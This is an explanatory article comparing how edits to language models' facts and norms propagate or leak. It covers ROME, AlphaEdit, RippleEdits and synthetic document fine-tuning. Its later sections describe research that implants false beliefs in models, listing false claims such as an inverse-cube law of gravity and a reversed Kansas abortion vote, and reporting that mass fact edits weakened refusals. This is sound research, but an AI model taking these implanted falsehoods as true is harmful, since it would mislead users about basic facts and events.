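# Do changes to a language model's norms spread the way changes to its facts do?

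## What it means for an edit to spread

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and after further training it can answer questions, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer. People often want to change one thing about a finished model, such as an outdated fact or a habit of flattering its users. An edit, in the broad sense, is any deliberate, targeted change to what a model says or does.

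An edit usually has implications beyond what it directly changes. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but still place the Louvre in Paris. Most research on how edits spread concerns facts like these. Developers also edit norms, meaning the moral judgements, rules, values and character traits that guide a model's behaviour, but it is often unclear what else should change when a norm does.

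### Weights and activations

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often many billions) it uses to calculate a prediction from an input. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the predictions. No single weight is labelled "Eiffel Tower", but in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) propose that some middle layers work like a lookup table, in which the name of a subject is the key and the stored properties of that subject are the value. Their proposal covers only facts about named things, so it does not establish that a model stores norms the same way.

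Activations are the numbers that the weights produce while the model runs. Unlike the weights, they are discarded when the run ends. The model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector until the last one yields a prediction. Researchers can also change activations during a run. To find out where in the model a fact comes from, Meng and colleagues scramble the subject's name at the input, then restore individual activations to their normal values and check whether the right answer returns.

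### Five ways to make an edit

The simplest edit is a prompt, such as writing "Assume that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before a question or telling the model to be blunt. The prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the edit lasts only while the prompt stays in the input.

A weight edit changes selected weights directly. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, treats one weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a lookup table. To make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", ROME first finds the vector $k$ that the model produces when it processes "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a vector $v$ that leads to the new completion when it replaces the layer's normal output. Finally, it changes $W$ so that $Wk = v$, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible.

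Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, typically conversations in which the model behaves as the trainer wants. The training procedure adjusts whichever weights make these examples more probable, without anyone choosing those weights in advance. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them.

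Training on documents uses the same method with different material. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes many texts in which some claim or description is true, such as travel guides, news items and encyclopedia entries from a world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do the same for values in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They train models on documents that discuss how the model should behave and why, before showing it any examples of the behaviour. A public dataset of the same name includes a mock survey of the cheese preferences of Llama, Meta's model, and a review of an organic Monterey Jack with Llama as the reviewer.

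A steering vector edits a model's activations while it runs. Researchers record activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that lack it, and often use the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction $v$. They then replace an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour, a negative one should weaken it, and setting $\alpha$ to zero undoes the edit.

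### Facts and norms

A fact is a claim about how the world is. Model-editing researchers usually write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, stands in, Paris).

A moral judgement is a verdict on an action, such as "cheating on an exam shows dishonesty". Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, put such verdicts into the same three-part form as facts so that tools made for editing facts can be used on them. A rule prescribes conduct, such as "be honest" or, from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A value is a concern used to rank options across many situations, such as a preference for things ordinary people can afford. Not every custom expresses a value. *The Culture Within* (2026), which maps documented cultural preferences to values, assigns one only when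 the custom states or strongly implies a motivational goal, and predicts that many greeting styles and table manners will have none. A trait is a stable behavioural tendency, such as sycophancy, which is telling people what they would like to hear.

Developers combine values and rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's main document on model behaviour as covering both background values and explicit rules. Askell and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, generally favour values and judgement and try to explain the rules they keep.

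A fact shows mainly in what a model asserts, while a norm can show in what it asserts, what it does, or both. For example, a model might describe cheating as creative and still refuse to help a student cheat. Changing what a model knows also doesn't necessarily change what it aims to do. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* imagines a chatbot whose developers erase every association it has with poisonous mushrooms. If the chatbot had been inclined to mislead people about mushrooms, it would still be inclined to, and it could still talk them out of taking precautions.

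### Propagation, leakage and three meanings of "close"

Spillover is any change in something the edit did not target. It is called propagation if it ought to happen because it follows from the edit, and leakage if it ought not to happen. An edit can fail to propagate and also leak. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model might still say the tower is in France and also say that the Louvre is in Rome.

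The literature has several names for these things. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "generalization" and "overgeneralization". "Ripple effects" is the most common term, but its meaning varies. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, uses it for the further changes that an edit requires. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for changes that nobody intended.

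Researchers look for either by questioning the model about the edit's neighbourhood, meaning the facts, judgements or behaviours close to the edited one. "Close" has three meanings here, and something can be close in one sense but not in another.

Spreading can mean that one statement logically follows from another. For example, if the tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, then the tower is in Italy.

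Closeness can mean similarity of topic or wording. The Louvre is close to the Eiffel Tower in this sense, although moving one implies nothing about where the other is. Meng and colleagues test neighbourhoods with such cases, using nearby subjects that share the old answer and should keep it. Sentences with similar wording can also have opposite meanings. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" differs from the edited one only by the word "not", and "Syria" is now the wrong way to finish it.

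Finally, it can mean that the model's own internals tie two things together, whether or not a person would see a link. Qin and colleagues measure this through gradients. A fact's gradient records how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects the probability of the fact's answer. For two facts with questions $q_x, q_y$ and answers $a_x, a_y$, their score is

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

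which is 1 when both facts depend on the weights $\theta$ in the same proportions and near 0 when they depend on them in unrelated ways. Baser and colleagues compare activations instead: they take the vector at the last token of each subject's name, in one middle layer, and compute the cosine between the two. Their illustration is an update to a political fact that disturbs a musical one.

This last meaning matters because an edit changes weights or activations and is not directly guided by what a sentence implies. Logic determines which other facts should change when one fact does. If Qin and colleagues are right that facts stored in similar ways respond alike to an update, even when they are unrelated or contradict each other, then storage strongly affects which facts actually change.

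### The tower and the exam

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Several other answers should change with it:

- the country it stands in, and the language on the street outside;
- its location under any other name, such as "la Tour Eiffel";
- the sights near the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where it used to stand;
- any list of famous towers in Rome.

Other facts should stay the same. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, use this same edit, and by their standard it remains true that the tower was completed in 1889 and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. The Louvre and Notre-Dame should also stay in Paris, and the Colosseum in Rome. But the edit may affect much more inside the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists internal features that appear or disappear with this edit. Those that appear include features for Roman history,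 mythology and the Church, though the tower's new location implies nothing about these subjects.

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome settles most, but not all, of what else should change. If the tower was built in Rome, the Paris World's Fair of 1889 lost its entrance arch, but if it was shipped there last year, the fair still had it. Hase and colleagues make the general point with the statement "The Space Needle is in London", which comes without a source, evidence or a surrounding conversation. They add that many edits leave several possible worlds open. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address. But the doubt about the tower concerns its history. Either way, the tower is now in Italy and the Louvre is still in Paris.

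One edit from Ripa and Davies changes "cheating on an exam shows dishonesty" to "cheating on an exam shows creativity". The new verdict should carry over to rewordings such as "bending the rules during an exam", and judgements unrelated to cheating, honesty or creativity should stay the same. It is less clear whether the old judgement has to go, because an act can be both creative and dishonest, whereas a tower cannot stand in two cities. Calling cheating creative also doesn't settle whether it is wrong or whether the model should help with it.

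What else should change depends on why cheating now counts as creative. The table works through three possible reasons.

| Neighbouring case | "This exam tests nothing worth knowing" | "Clever deceit is admirable" | "Originality is what matters most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending the rules during the same exam | changes | changes | changes |
| Telling an elaborate lie to escape a fine | stays | changes | probably changes |
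| Handing in honest but unoriginal work | stays | stays | changes, for the worse |
| The model's own honesty with users | stays | may change | unclear |

All three reasons fit the edited sentence equally well. Moral philosophy offers one constraint, that like cases deserve like judgements, but which cases are alike depends on the reason. Ripa and Davies expect similar but distinct actions to keep their original judgements, which amounts to choosing a narrow reading. That is a sensible convention for a test, but it involves a choice that keeping the Louvre in Paris does not.

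Some norms have clearer logical consequences than this. For example, a rule against all lying entails a rule against white lies. The consequences are least clear for single judgements and examples of behaviour, where the principle has to be guessed. Li and colleagues base an experiment on that ambiguity. A set of stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, is consistent with valuing affordability, with favouring American things, or with only a taste in cheese. A prompt or a document can state which reason applies, but an (action, verb, judgement) triple and a steering vector have no place to record it.

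### Two kinds of spread

Changes in norms can spread to new topics or to other traits, and the two call for different tests.

A trait can spread to new topics, as when a model that has learned to prefer affordable cheese also prefers affordable clothes and transport. Li and colleagues measure this by testing for the same value in subjects that the training examples didn't cover.

An edit that makes a model more cooperative might also make it more willing to carry out harmful requests. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measure such side effects in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* by raising one trait at a time and scoring the model on every trait in their set. They call the change in the chosen trait the on-target effect and changes in the others "spillover". Askell and colleagues worry that the rule on professional help could cause a change of this kind.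 A model that learned to follow the rule even where it did the person no good might come to treat itself as an entity that puts protecting itself from blame ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to.

An edit can spread to new topics or to other traits, and either kind of spread can be propagation (wanted) or leakage (unwanted). Someone who uses examples about cheese to train a model to be thrifty probably wants it to be thrifty about clothes too, but someone who edits its judgement about one bad exam probably does not want its judgements about tax returns to change. Making a model more honest should reduce flattery, since flattery partly involves saying untrue things, but should not make the model rude. The distinction between a new topic and another trait also depends on how finely a researcher divides up traits. Suppose a model that has learned to excuse exam cheating starts to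 mislead customers about refunds. A researcher who measures "dishonesty" would count this as one trait spreading to a new topic, while one who scores academic and commercial honesty separately would count it as one trait affecting another.

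## How far an edit to a single fact reaches

Facts are the natural baseline for comparison with norms because changing a fact mostly determines what else should change, and because researchers have methods that rewrite one fact at a time. How far such an edit spreads depends heavily on what these methods do inside the model.

### Writing a fact into one layer

A weight editor replaces the object in a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, stands in, Paris → Rome). ROME and related methods make the change in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token (a word or word fragment) separately. An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a long list of activations, called the key $k$, and the second, $W$, turns the key into an output $Wk$, called the value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion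 Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes the key as encoding the subject, and the value as encoding the relation and object together. To change the tower's location, the editor keeps the tower's key and changes $W$ so that this key produces a new value.

ROME reads its key $k_*$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens. Its search for a value $v_*$ that yields "Rome" also penalises any change in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. It then solves for the matrix $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ and otherwise changes the stored pairs of keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. The solution that Meng and colleagues derive is

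$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top,$$

where they estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the single vector $v_* - Wk_*$, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

The same formula shows what the edit does to everything else that passes through the layer. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

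$$(\hat W - W)k' = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction equals 1 for the edited key and is close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. If another fact's key falls in between, the layer adds part of the "Rome" change to that fact's value. The formula does not depend on whether that fact should change.

### Why the edit follows the subject's words

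Because the key comes from the subject's name, the update acts when the model reads that name. A prompt that mentions the Eiffel Tower triggers the new value whether it is about the tower's location, height or builder. A question about the sights near the Champ de Mars doesn't mention the tower, so it produces different keys and the update barely affects it.

Park and Jo edited two diffusion language models at several positions in the sentence to test how much the position matters. These models fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and much worse at positions after it. Left-to-right models recall facts at the same position, so the dependence on the subject isn't limited to one architecture.

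Even the same name yields somewhat different keys in different sentences. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the subject's key in 500 editing prompts with its key in a rewording of each. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and the edits' success on reworded questions also fell. The paper also cites a 2022 investigation by Thibodeau, who found that ROME edits often fail in the reverse direction. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still leave it off a list of Rome's famous towers.

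Ripa and Davies apply ROME to moral judgements by replacing the subject with an action phrase, such as "cheating on an exam", and computing the update from the phrase's last token.

### Sparing the facts already stored

ROME limits the disturbance to other facts without ruling it out, and small disturbances add up over many edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add a step that restricts where the update can go. They collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions that the stored keys use. AlphaEdit discards these, puts the remaining ones in a matrix $\hat U$, and multiplies the planned update $\Delta$ by $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

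$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and the layer's output for the sampled facts stays as it was.

The protection is approximate in practice because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below $10^{-2}$. They made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and checked whether it gave a higher probability to the new answer for each edited fact and to the old answer for similar subjects. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edits and 67.9% on the similar subjects, compared with 64.4% and 49.4% for ROME. The unedited model scored 89.5% on the similar subjects, so AlphaEdit still changed many answers it should have preserved.

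Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the method's main results and then made more edits. Performance was maintained through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and the method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. Large numbers of factual edits also weakened the models' refusals on a safety test. None of the edits concerned refusing, so enough changes to facts can affect a norm.

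### Testing the consequences

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to check what follows from an edit. They say it contains 5,000 edits, but the three subsets they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 invented changes to randomly chosen entities and 1,000 invented changes to popular ones. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test queries on average.

The paper's opening example is the edit "Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp", which implies that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The benchmark has six kinds of test, and the examples below show what each could look like for this edit.

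| Test | Example question | Right answer | Checks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Jack Depp's sister? | Lily-Rose Depp | propagation |
| Compositionality I: the edit plus a fact about the new object | What is the profession of Jack Depp's father? | Actor | propagation |
| Compositionality II: a fact about someone else plus the edit | Who is the father of Vanessa Paradis's son? | Johnny Depp | propagation |
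| Subject aliasing | Who is the father of John Christopher Depp III? | Johnny Depp | propagation |
| Preservation | Which child does Johnny Depp have besides Jack? | Lily-Rose Depp, as before | leakage |
| Relation specificity | When was Jack Depp born? | The same date as before | leakage |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only queries that the model could answer correctly beforehand. Even so, the weight editors they tested averaged between 38% and 66% correct. These were ROME, MEMIT (an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers) and MEND (a trained network that turns an ordinary training gradient into a more local edit). Scores varied greatly by test. On aliases, they were at least 86.8% in every setting. On logical generalisation, ROME in GPT-J scored 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular entities have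 more related facts to update.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a method that left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. A likely reason is that the new fact is in the model's input along with the question, so the model can combine it with other knowledge, whereas a weight edit has to take effect at the right place and moment in the computation.

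In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It declined to answer in 45%, for example with "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. In most of these failures, the edit had disturbed the neighbouring fact without correctly updating it.

Edited models do even worse on questions that require longer chains of facts. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tests questions such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak. Each question depends on two to four facts, at least one of which is edited. Before any edit, GPT-J could recall each of these facts on its own and answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. Prompting it to write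 out its reasoning raised this to 19.9%, so part of the difficulty is combining the facts within a single pass through the layers.

He and colleagues trace some of that difficulty to the layer where the edit is made, because an edit in one layer can't work well for both steps of a two-step question. To answer such a question in one pass, a model has to find the first answer in an early layer so that later layers can use it. When they edited the fact needed for the first step, GPT-J answered 28.3% of the questions correctly with the edit in layer 5 and 3.3% with the edit in layer 20. When they edited the fact needed for the second step, it answered 3.9% correctly with the edit in layer 5 and 10.0% with the edit in layer 20.

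To fix this, the experimenters wrote the same fact into six layers. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity, the share of similar subjects that keep their old answer, fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The model's text also became much more repetitive. When the experimenters wrote the fact more strongly, propagation and leakage both increased.

### Scores in 2026

The overall picture has changed little since 2023. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) ran several methods on the same 100 RippleEdits edits and checked in every run that the edit had succeeded. Retrieving the new fact and putting it in the prompt scored 0.40 in GPT-J and 0.44 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaEdit scored 0.14 and 0.17, and ROME scored 0.13 and 0.15. Unedited Qwen also scored 0.15, so ROME edits did not raise its overall score.

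*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports a similar gap between the edit and its consequences for 120 edits to popular entities in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2. After editing with ROME, the models got 96% to 99% of the edited facts right, but they scored 0.20 to 0.22 on Compositionality I and 0.00 to 0.04 on Compositionality II.

Their results also count against the claim that prompting works well in general. They tested a method that puts worked examples of edits before the question, and it scored below 0.10 on Compositionality I and zero on Compositionality II. The "Imagine that" prompt did far better in 2023, which suggests that results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model. Their own method changes activations instead of weights. It raised the Compositionality II score to 0.45 and 0.25 in the two models, but only about 80% of its edits took hold.

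Another approach is to train a second network to produce updates that carry over to related facts. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) do this in *PropMEND* and report better results on RippleEdits. The second network is as large as the model it edits. They tested the method only on single edits with short answers, and in preliminary trials it tended to damage longer answers.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own edits and queries. The models whose weights were edited are also small by 2026 standards, with at most 20 billion parameters. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's accuracy rose with model size, so these scores may understate what the same methods would achieve in the largest current models.

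### Gradient similarity

Editing one fact changes some related facts but not others. Qin and colleagues note that direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, but the success rate for facts that follow from the edit rarely exceeds 50%. To explain which related facts change, they propose gradient similarity, the degree to which two facts depend on the same weights.

A short calculation shows why it should matter. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gradients for the edited fact and a related one, a small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$ changes the probability of the related fact's answer by approximately

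$$\eta\, g_x^\top g_y = \eta\,\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert g_y\rVert\,\cos(g_x, g_y).$$

The last factor is GradSim, their similarity score. If it is near 1, training on one fact also strengthens the other, and if it is near 0, the other fact hardly changes. The calculation only motivates using the score for ROME and MEMIT, the editors they tested, because these solve for an update instead of following the gradient.

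Qin and colleagues computed the score for pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 and compared it with how well each edit propagated. The correlation reached 0.85 in the best case. It appeared on the four RippleEdits tests in which an answer should change, but was not significant on the two in which the answer should stay the same.

A related fact with a high score can still move to the wrong answer. After the edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, the models wrongly completed the negated sentence with "Syria" as well, because the plain and negated sentences have very similar gradients. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the edited fact's gradient was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic". Edits made in English or Chinese mostly failed to carry over to the other language,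 and the similarities between the two languages were close to zero.

Similarity between activations predicts the size of the disturbance better than similarity between gradients. Baser and colleagues tested five editors on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, editing one fact in each pair. The similarity of the subjects' activations had a rank correlation of about 0.70 to 0.92 with how far the unedited fact's prediction shifted, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which may have raised the correlations for both measures. The result fits the algebra of ROME because all five editors write to MLP layers using the subject's key, and Baser and colleagues compare activations at that same token. It may not hold for fine-tuning, which can change weights anywhere. They also measured only the size of each shift, not whether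 it was right or wrong.

### Propagation and leakage together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes side by side. For each edit they listed a set $\mathcal C_c$ of related facts that should change and a set $\mathcal C_s$ that should stay. If a footballer changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team should change and the player's nationality should not. The positive ripple rate is the share of $\mathcal C_c$ for which the edited model gives the right new answer:

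$$\text{PRR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C_c|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal C_c} \mathbf 1\{\text{new answer } i \text{ is correct after the edit}\}.$$

The negative ripple rate is the share of $\mathcal C_s$ that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it:

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C_s|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal C_s} \mathbf 1\{\text{answer } j \text{ is correct before the edit and wrong after it}\}.$$

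Averaged over five editors on GPT-J, edits updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. A perfect editor would score 100% and 0%. The 62.5% is not directly comparable with Singh's lower scores, because Huang and colleagues generated their own neighbourhoods with logical rules.

AlphaEdit had the highest negative rate of the five, 71.2%, despite its protection for stored facts, possibly because many of the facts at risk share a subject with the edit. For example, the Eiffel Tower's height and location have almost the same key, so no projection can block a change to one without also blocking a change to the other.

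Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits into thirds by three properties of the unedited model and compared the two rates across the groups.

- Key-space coupling is the cosine similarity between the key of the edited fact and the key of a neighbour. Leakage rose with it. Propagation was highest at moderate similarity and could fall when the keys were very close.
- Pre-trained entanglement is gradient similarity computed within the edited layer, using log-probabilities. For most editors, propagation rose with it, while its link to leakage was weaker.
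- Local neighbourhood sensitivity measures how tightly the keys of the facts that should stay cluster together. It is the inverse of their mean squared distance from their average, $\lambda = \big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert^2\big)^{-1}$. Dense clusters went with more leakage and no comparable gain in propagation.

These patterns are correlational, as Huang and colleagues state. They measured existing neighbourhoods and did not vary one property while holding the rest fixed. Facts with dense neighbourhoods may also differ from others in other ways, such as how often they appear in the training data.

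The mechanism of weight editing does give a reason to expect the two kinds of spillover to go together. Suppose the edit has to change the layer's output for key $k$ by $r$, so that the update satisfies $\Delta k = r$. Write the key of a fact that should stay as $k_n = ak + e$, where $e$ is the part perpendicular to $k$. The output for that fact then changes by

$$\Delta k_n = ar + \Delta e.$$

If the keys nearly coincide, $a$ is close to 1 and $e$ is small, so the fact that should stay the same receives nearly the whole change. Facts that should change receive it in the same way, so close keys help the edit spread at first. They stop helping when facts with close keys need different answers. For example, a footballer's new team may imply a new league and a new country of residence, but pushing both answers toward the team's name gets neither right.

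The two rates do not always rise together, though. GLAME, an editor that draws on a knowledge graph, had the highest positive rate of the five (68.2%) and the lowest negative rate (54.5%). Huang and colleagues' method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), is designed to weaken the link between the rates further by planning new values for a whole neighbourhood of facts before changing any weights. One term in its objective discourages very different values for facts with similar keys. Another penalises large changes to facts whose keys are close to those of facts that should stay the same. If too many of the planned values fail to produce the right answers, JNO cancels the edit. Otherwise, it writes them with an AlphaEdit-style update.

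On Llama 3, JNO scored between 58% and 73% on three measures of propagation, compared with 43% to 63% for AlphaEdit. On two measures of preservation, it scored between 64% and 72%, compared with 41% to 56% for AlphaEdit. Removing JNO's penalty on changes near preserved facts lowered preservation by 16 to 19 points but propagation by less than 2. Removing its term for similar keys lowered propagation by about 11 points and preservation by 4 to 5. An editing method can therefore control propagation and preservation partly independently.

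However, much of JNO's propagation comes from outside the model, because the method generates the related facts that should change and edits them along with the original one. The other editors in this comparison received the same lists, so the scores measure how well an editor can install a fact together with its listed consequences. This is closer to synthetic document fine-tuning, where the training texts can spell out the consequences. It is still unclear how far an edit spreads to consequences missing from the list, and Huang and colleagues suggest withholding some from the list as a stricter test.

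## Facts taught through many documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of texts, which can describe a new fact's causes, its consequences and people's reactions to it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this makes a model believe a fact in *Believe It or Not*, and compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit. Their running example is the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F.

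### Writing a world in which the fact is true

The process starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, the context describes a discoverer, a brain-imaging study that explains the effect and a hedge fund that profits from it. A context can also specify details that a bare claim leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the year might have a different length, or some mechanism might keep it the same. The writer of the context can say which, and this removes much of the ambiguity that Hase and colleagues found in edits like "The Space Needle is in London".

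A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, proposes specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. Revision helped most when it made the documents state the claim more directly and agree with the universe context. Making them more realistic helped much less.

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for a single fact, at a cost of about $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, on the mixture. The model learns to predict each next token, as it did when it first learned from text. Every generated document begins with a fixed tag, which the training loss ignores. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, of which the first $m$ form the tag, the loss is

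$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model therefore learns what to write after the tag, but not to write the tag itself. In a separate test that varied the number of documents, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more kept strengthening belief in the least plausible facts.

### Why the mixture includes web pages

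All the generated documents concern one subject, so a model trained only on them can lower its loss by predicting that subject everywhere. This causes leakage, where the model brings up the subject without being asked about it. One implanted fact was that advisers to the US drug regulator had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one example of leakage, a user asks what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, and the model's answer mentions Relyvrio.

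The web pages provide text where mentioning the fact would be a bad prediction. The tag reduces leakage further, because the model can learn to mention the fact only after the tag. With both measures, the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did, but their belief in the fact was nearly as strong as without these measures.

Leakage also shows up in the activations. Slocum and colleagues took a smaller model trained on the documents alone and compared its activations on unrelated web text before and after that training. The average difference still encoded the fact. When they added this difference to the activations as a steering vector, the model wrote text that resembled the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that training on fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated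 text, weakens this internal bias. Using fewer documents also weakens the belief, though.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" by three measures: whether the model uses a taught fact in related contexts, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for things it already treats as true.

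The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility. The knowledge cutoff is the date when the model's original training data ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: conflicts with basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle: a plausible technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and grows stronger |
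| An event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| An event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake claim counts as egregious. For the comparison with prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence claims and turned each into an edit. AlphaEdit was built for short triples, so this format puts it at a disadvantage. A clause such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" loses its connection to the rest of the story when it stands alone, and adding the missing context makes the edit less precise.

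#### Use in related tasks

Three tests check whether a model uses the fact when nobody asks about it directly. For the cake claim, they include:

- a downstream task, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- a causal implication, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment;
- a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several guessed quantities), such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out at their usual temperature.

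Another model classified each answer as fitting the false world or the real one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. Document training and prompting both made models use the implanted facts at high rates in downstream tasks, except for the egregious facts, and both also affected the less direct reasoning. AlphaEdit largely failed on all three tests. Document training sometimes changed answers on distantly related topics. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

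Some of this spread may be recall instead of inference. The universe context already includes possible implications of the claim, and the judge of the Fermi estimates looked for specific details from the false world. In one transcript, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim estimates that graduate programmes combining psychology and finance bring in $66 million, citing the invented brain study and hedge fund as reasons for demand. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model each estimate about $23 million. A model that brings up its implanted fact too readily would score well on such a test, so a high score may reflect leakage as well as propagation.

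#### Resistance to challenge

Facts taught through document training withstood challenges better than facts given in a prompt. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, while the model trained on documents still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Across the 24 facts, this warning lowered belief only slightly after document training but substantially after prompting.

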